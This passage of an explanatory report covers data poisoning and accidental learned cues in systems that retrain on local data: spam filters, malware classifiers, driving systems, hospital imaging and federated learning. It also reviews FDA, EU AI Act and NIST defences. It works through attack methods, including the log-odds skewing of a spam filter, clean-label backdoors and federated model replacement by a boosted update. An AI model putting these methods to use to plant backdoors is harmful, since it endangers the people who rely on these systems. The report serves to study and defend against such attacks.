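The case for limiting how much data any one source can supply also rests mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The limit should be a number of examples, not just a percentage, because the language-model experiments found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. For video, the operator can also discard near-identical frames. Experiments on statistical skew support this indirectly, since repeating the examples that matched a cue made networks rely on it more. But a limit for each junction wouldn't have prevented just three billboards from causing the 21-point loss, and an attacker with many accounts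 can pose as many sources.

Keeping earlier models takes few resources and limits how long a fault lasts once someone finds it. Pawlak and colleagues tested automatic rollback, but the operator can also restore an old model by hand. The restored model must predate the cue, so the operator needs to keep several models, along with the data behind each update. They can then return to the last model they trust and retrain it without the suspect images, so they don't lose all the later improvements. Knowing about this defence isn't enough to defeat it, but an attacker can wait until every saved model has learned the cue.

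## Systems in use that update on local data

Many systems in daily use also learn from new data. The kind of system affects how easily an outsider can place a cue in that data and how much time the operator has to check the data. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual products vary.

| System | Who can influence the inputs | Where the labels come from | When the model changes |
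|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Anyone who sends email | Users' reports and the provider's own checks | Continuously |
| Malware classifier | Anyone who submits files | Antivirus signatures and other outside methods | Continuously |
| Driving system | Anyone who can alter a street | The developer's staff and software | With software releases |
| Medical software | Patients, staff and equipment at the hospital | Clinicians' judgements or patients' outcomes | Anywhere from less than once a year to continuously |
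| Model trained across many devices | Each device's user | Often the user's own behaviour | After each round of training |

### Filters and chatbots that learn from the public

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy cited earlier, list three recorded poisoning attacks. All three targeted systems that kept updating on material from the public:

- In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations in real time. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft withdrew it.
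- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, so that it would let their later malicious messages through.
- Someone used a popular virus-sharing platform to submit similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The aim was to make the VirusTotal service misclassify that family.

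Vassilev and colleagues take these cases from other publications and don't report how much any of the models changed. None of the three is a clear example of a backdoor with a trigger. The Gmail attack comes closest, because the attackers wanted to benefit later from what the filter had learned.

A spam filter can learn a harmful cue even when every message has the right label. In early research that Vassilev and colleagues describe, attackers created spam containing long sequences of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate mail. The attackers knew the training method, the features and the training data.

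A simplified filter shows how this works. Suppose it has learned from 10,000 legitimate messages and 10,000 spam messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 200 of the legitimate ones and 20 of the spam. The log-odds that the word contributes are

$$\ln\frac{200/10{,}000}{20/10{,}000} = 2.30$$

in favour of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 1,000 more spam messages, all containing "invoice", and the filter's operator correctly labels them as spam. The log-odds become

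$$\ln\frac{200/10{,}000}{1{,}020/11{,}000} = -1.53$$

so the word now counts as evidence of spam. The same arithmetic works in reverse. If many harmless messages share an unusual phrase, the filter will learn that the phrase is a sign of legitimate mail, and a spammer could use it later. That would be a clean-label backdoor, although this example is an inference and not a recorded case.

Another early attack targeted Polygraph, which generated signatures for computer worms from features shared by suspicious network traffic. The attackers created suspicious traffic with a fake feature in common, so Polygraph produced misleading signatures.

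The evidence of clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers comes from experiments. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study in which researchers installed them in classifiers for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. Two defences that look for unusual groups of training examples failed to stop them. In another study, researchers took the triggers for an Android classifier from pieces of harmless software, so the triggers would not look malicious.

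### Driving systems

Developers of driving systems generally collect recordings from their cars, retrain the perception model centrally rather than in each car, and send it to the whole fleet as a software update. This gives them more time than a spam filter's operator has to check the labels and test the new model.

Central retraining also mixes recordings from one town with those from many others. If an attacker put billboards at 37 junctions, as in the simulated town, and the developer's data covered 100,000 junctions, 0.037% of the junctions in the data would have these billboards. As in the log-odds example, the model would learn the cue more slowly, but the cue would be just as reliable where it appears.

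The share could be much higher if the developer selects recordings in which the current model did badly. Suppose this narrows the data to 1,000 junctions, including all 37 from the new town, where accuracy is low. The billboards would then affect 3.7% of the junctions. This selection makes sense for improving the model, but it also favours data from places where a planted cue would help most.

None of the three recorded attacks involved a vehicle, and the 2024 review mentioned earlier found no known real-world incident of this kind. The evidence for driving systems comes from simulations, public datasets and small physical trials.

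### Hospital-specific cues

Medical imaging provides strong evidence that models learn local cues without any attacker. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, and about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health did. A network could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time, so the source was a strong cue for the diagnosis.

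Zech and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. A network trained on two hospital systems reached 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking images from the original two systems only by which system they came from gave 0.861.

Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so some were probably wrong. But the cue didn't depend on those errors, because an image from Mount Sinai would have been much more likely to show pneumonia even if every label had been correct.

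Retraining on data from a single hospital removes the difference between hospitals, but the data still contains differences within that hospital. Very ill patients, for example, often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. A model that can recognise the machine can use it as a sign of disease, and its accuracy will fall if the hospital starts using portable machines for healthier patients.

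These networks were research models, not medical products that had retrained in use. The results show that hospital data can contain such cues and that networks can learn them, but not how often this happens in approved devices.

### What FDA checks before medical software updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for retraining medical devices already on the market. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

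FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain three parts: a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA kept these parts in the current version, issued in August 2025. That version also covers labelling and when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

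Under the 2024 version, an update can apply to every device or only to those at a particular hospital, and it can be manual or automatic. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them and discuss them with the agency. The plan should state how often updates will happen, and they could be continuous.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it on new data to improve its performance at specific sites for patients with a particular condition. Before updating the software at those sites, the manufacturer checks the recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events. If the manufacturer has to judge correctness by a different standard from the one in the plan, it would need a new submission.

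FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data separate from training data and compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If the new version fails the plan's criteria and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it should record the failure and not release the update. FDA doesn't intend to review the adequacy of an update again if it follows the plan, so the choice of tests in the plan is important.

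Separate test data from the same hospital would have the same blind spot as the local test images in the traffic-light experiment. But the FDA also asks which subgroups need separate evaluation, and gives images from different acquisition protocols as an example. Evaluating those images separately could reveal the portable-machine cue.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 test images. Of the 500 from portable machines, 400 show pneumonia, and of the 500 from fixed machines, 50 do. A model that looks only at the machine would answer "pneumonia" for every portable image and "no pneumonia" for every fixed one:

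| Images | With pneumonia, correctly classified | Without pneumonia, correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Portable machine | 400 of 400 | 0 of 100 |
| Fixed machine | 0 of 50 | 450 of 450 |
| All | 400 of 450 | 450 of 550 |

Overall accuracy is 85%, which might look acceptable, but the separate results show that the model can't recognise pneumonia. Like Group DRO, the test works only for cues that somebody has recorded.

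FDA also asks how manufacturers prevent malicious addition or deletion of data and overtraining on repeated data. Access controls could stop someone from editing the dataset, but not from changing what the scanner or camera records. The questions about "challenging cases" and returning to an earlier version are more useful here. A manufacturer could choose cases in which a suspected cue doesn't match the diagnosis, and restore the earlier version if the new one fails later. FDA offers these questions for manufacturers to consider, and not all of them apply to every device.

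### Models trained across many devices

In federated learning, each phone, hospital or other participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting weight changes to a central server. The server combines them and sends back a new model. In phone keyboards, for example, the model learns to predict the next word from what people type, so each user supplies both the inputs and the labels.

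The basic method averages the changes. If $n$ participants take part in a round and participant $i$ sends the change $u_i$, the new weights are

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

An attacker who controls a participant doesn't have to send an honest change. Suppose the attacker wants the weights to become $w^*$. If the others' changes nearly cancel out, the attacker can send

$$u_{\text{attacker}} = n\,(w^*-w_t)$$

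and averaging then produces approximately $w^*$. With 100 participants, the attacker simply multiplies the desired change by 100. Vassilev and colleagues call this model replacement. An attacker who wants to ruin the model's general accuracy usually has to control a large percentage of the participants, but one who wants errors on only a few inputs can use this kind of boosted update.

Limiting the size of each update and ignoring outliers when combining updates both make the attack harder, but attackers can design updates that get past outlier filters. Size limits, and the random noise that some systems add to protect privacy, give partial protection but usually lower the model's accuracy.

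A cue in the surroundings can install a backdoor even when every participant is honest. Suppose that 5 of 100 devices regularly encounter the cue and each sends a change of 1 to its weight, while the others send 0. The average is 0.05, so the cue gains a little weight each round. If the server used the median instead, the change would be 0 and the cue would gain no weight. But the median would also filter out a genuine feature of the five devices' surroundings, such as sideways traffic lights. If 60 devices encountered the cue, the median would be 1 and this defence would fail.

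The server's operator would have difficulty investigating, because the original data stay on the devices. In the traffic-light experiment, an operator could at least have looked through the images and noticed the billboards.

Vassilev and colleagues report that most federated backdoors fade unless the compromised participants take part regularly, although attackers can make them last longer by using weights the model rarely needs. An honest device beside a permanent cue may keep adding to the model's reliance on that cue as long as it takes part. This is an inference, since none of the three attacks they record was on a federated system.

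### Whether attackers would bother

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process. Simpler attacks are usually available. Altered inputs have made unpoisoned models mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign and misidentify people wearing glasses. An attacker who wants a car to misread a sign can try altering the sign. To use a planted cue, they would have to place it before data collection, wait for an update they may not be able to observe, and return to exploit it.

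This argument is convincing for most attacks on cars and hospitals, where the attacker needs physical access and may have only a small effect on the data. It is less convincing for spam and malware filters, because sending messages or submitting files costs very little and the people who benefit from a weakened filter already do both. Vassilev and colleagues also report that an attacker with limited money could control part of the public datasets that developers use for training.

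An attacker may also accept the wait if the planted cue turns an ordinary object into a trigger that works on every car in a fleet. A cue learned by accident, as in the pneumonia networks, can cause errors without any attacker, so the low likelihood of a deliberate attack doesn't justify skipping tests for such cues.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever the providers are based (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 15 of the Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of systems the Act classes as high-risk.

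Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains two provisions that matter for retraining. The first requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. The second requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data.

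These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, effective 27 July 2026. According to an independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the changes delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and by 12 months for the products in Annex I. The new dates are therefore 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

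Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to all the systems in the table. When the EU adopted the Act, the Annex I products included medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. Ordinary spam filters were not on the high-risk list, and the Act left road vehicles mainly to separate approval rules.

The rule on feedback loops is meant for a model that trains on its own predictions, where an early mistake can become a later label, so it doesn't fit the billboard images, which people label correctly without using the model's outputs. The rule on data poisoning fits better, since the attacker puts up the billboards to influence the training data, though someone could argue that altering a street isn't manipulating a dataset. An accidental cue isn't an attack, so only the general requirements for accuracy and robustness would cover it.

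Article 15 also doesn't specify a test for such cues. A provider might control access to its data, check every label and still release a model that relies on a billboard. As adopted, the Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the first assessment, an approach similar to FDA's change control plans.

### The NIST taxonomy

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues comes closest to describing the problem because it has separate categories for clean-label poisoning and clean-label backdoors. It is voluntary, and it describes known defences without requiring any of them. Several of those defences would not detect a cue that improves the model's performance.

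One defense, Reject on Negative Impact, removes a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate. This can catch some false labels, but it would keep an image with a matching billboard, because that image makes the model more accurate on local data. Records of where the data came from and proof that nobody has altered the files wouldn't help either, because the images are genuine.

Another defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among their predictions. If there are 50 parts and three poisoned images, at most three of the 50 models can learn from those images, so the vote changes only if it was already close. With billboards at every junction, all 50 models would learn from them, and the vote would offer no protection.

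Vassilev and colleagues also describe poison forensics, which traces an attack back to the training examples that caused it. An operator could use it to trace a misread red light to the images with billboards, but only after someone had noticed the error and suspected poisoning.
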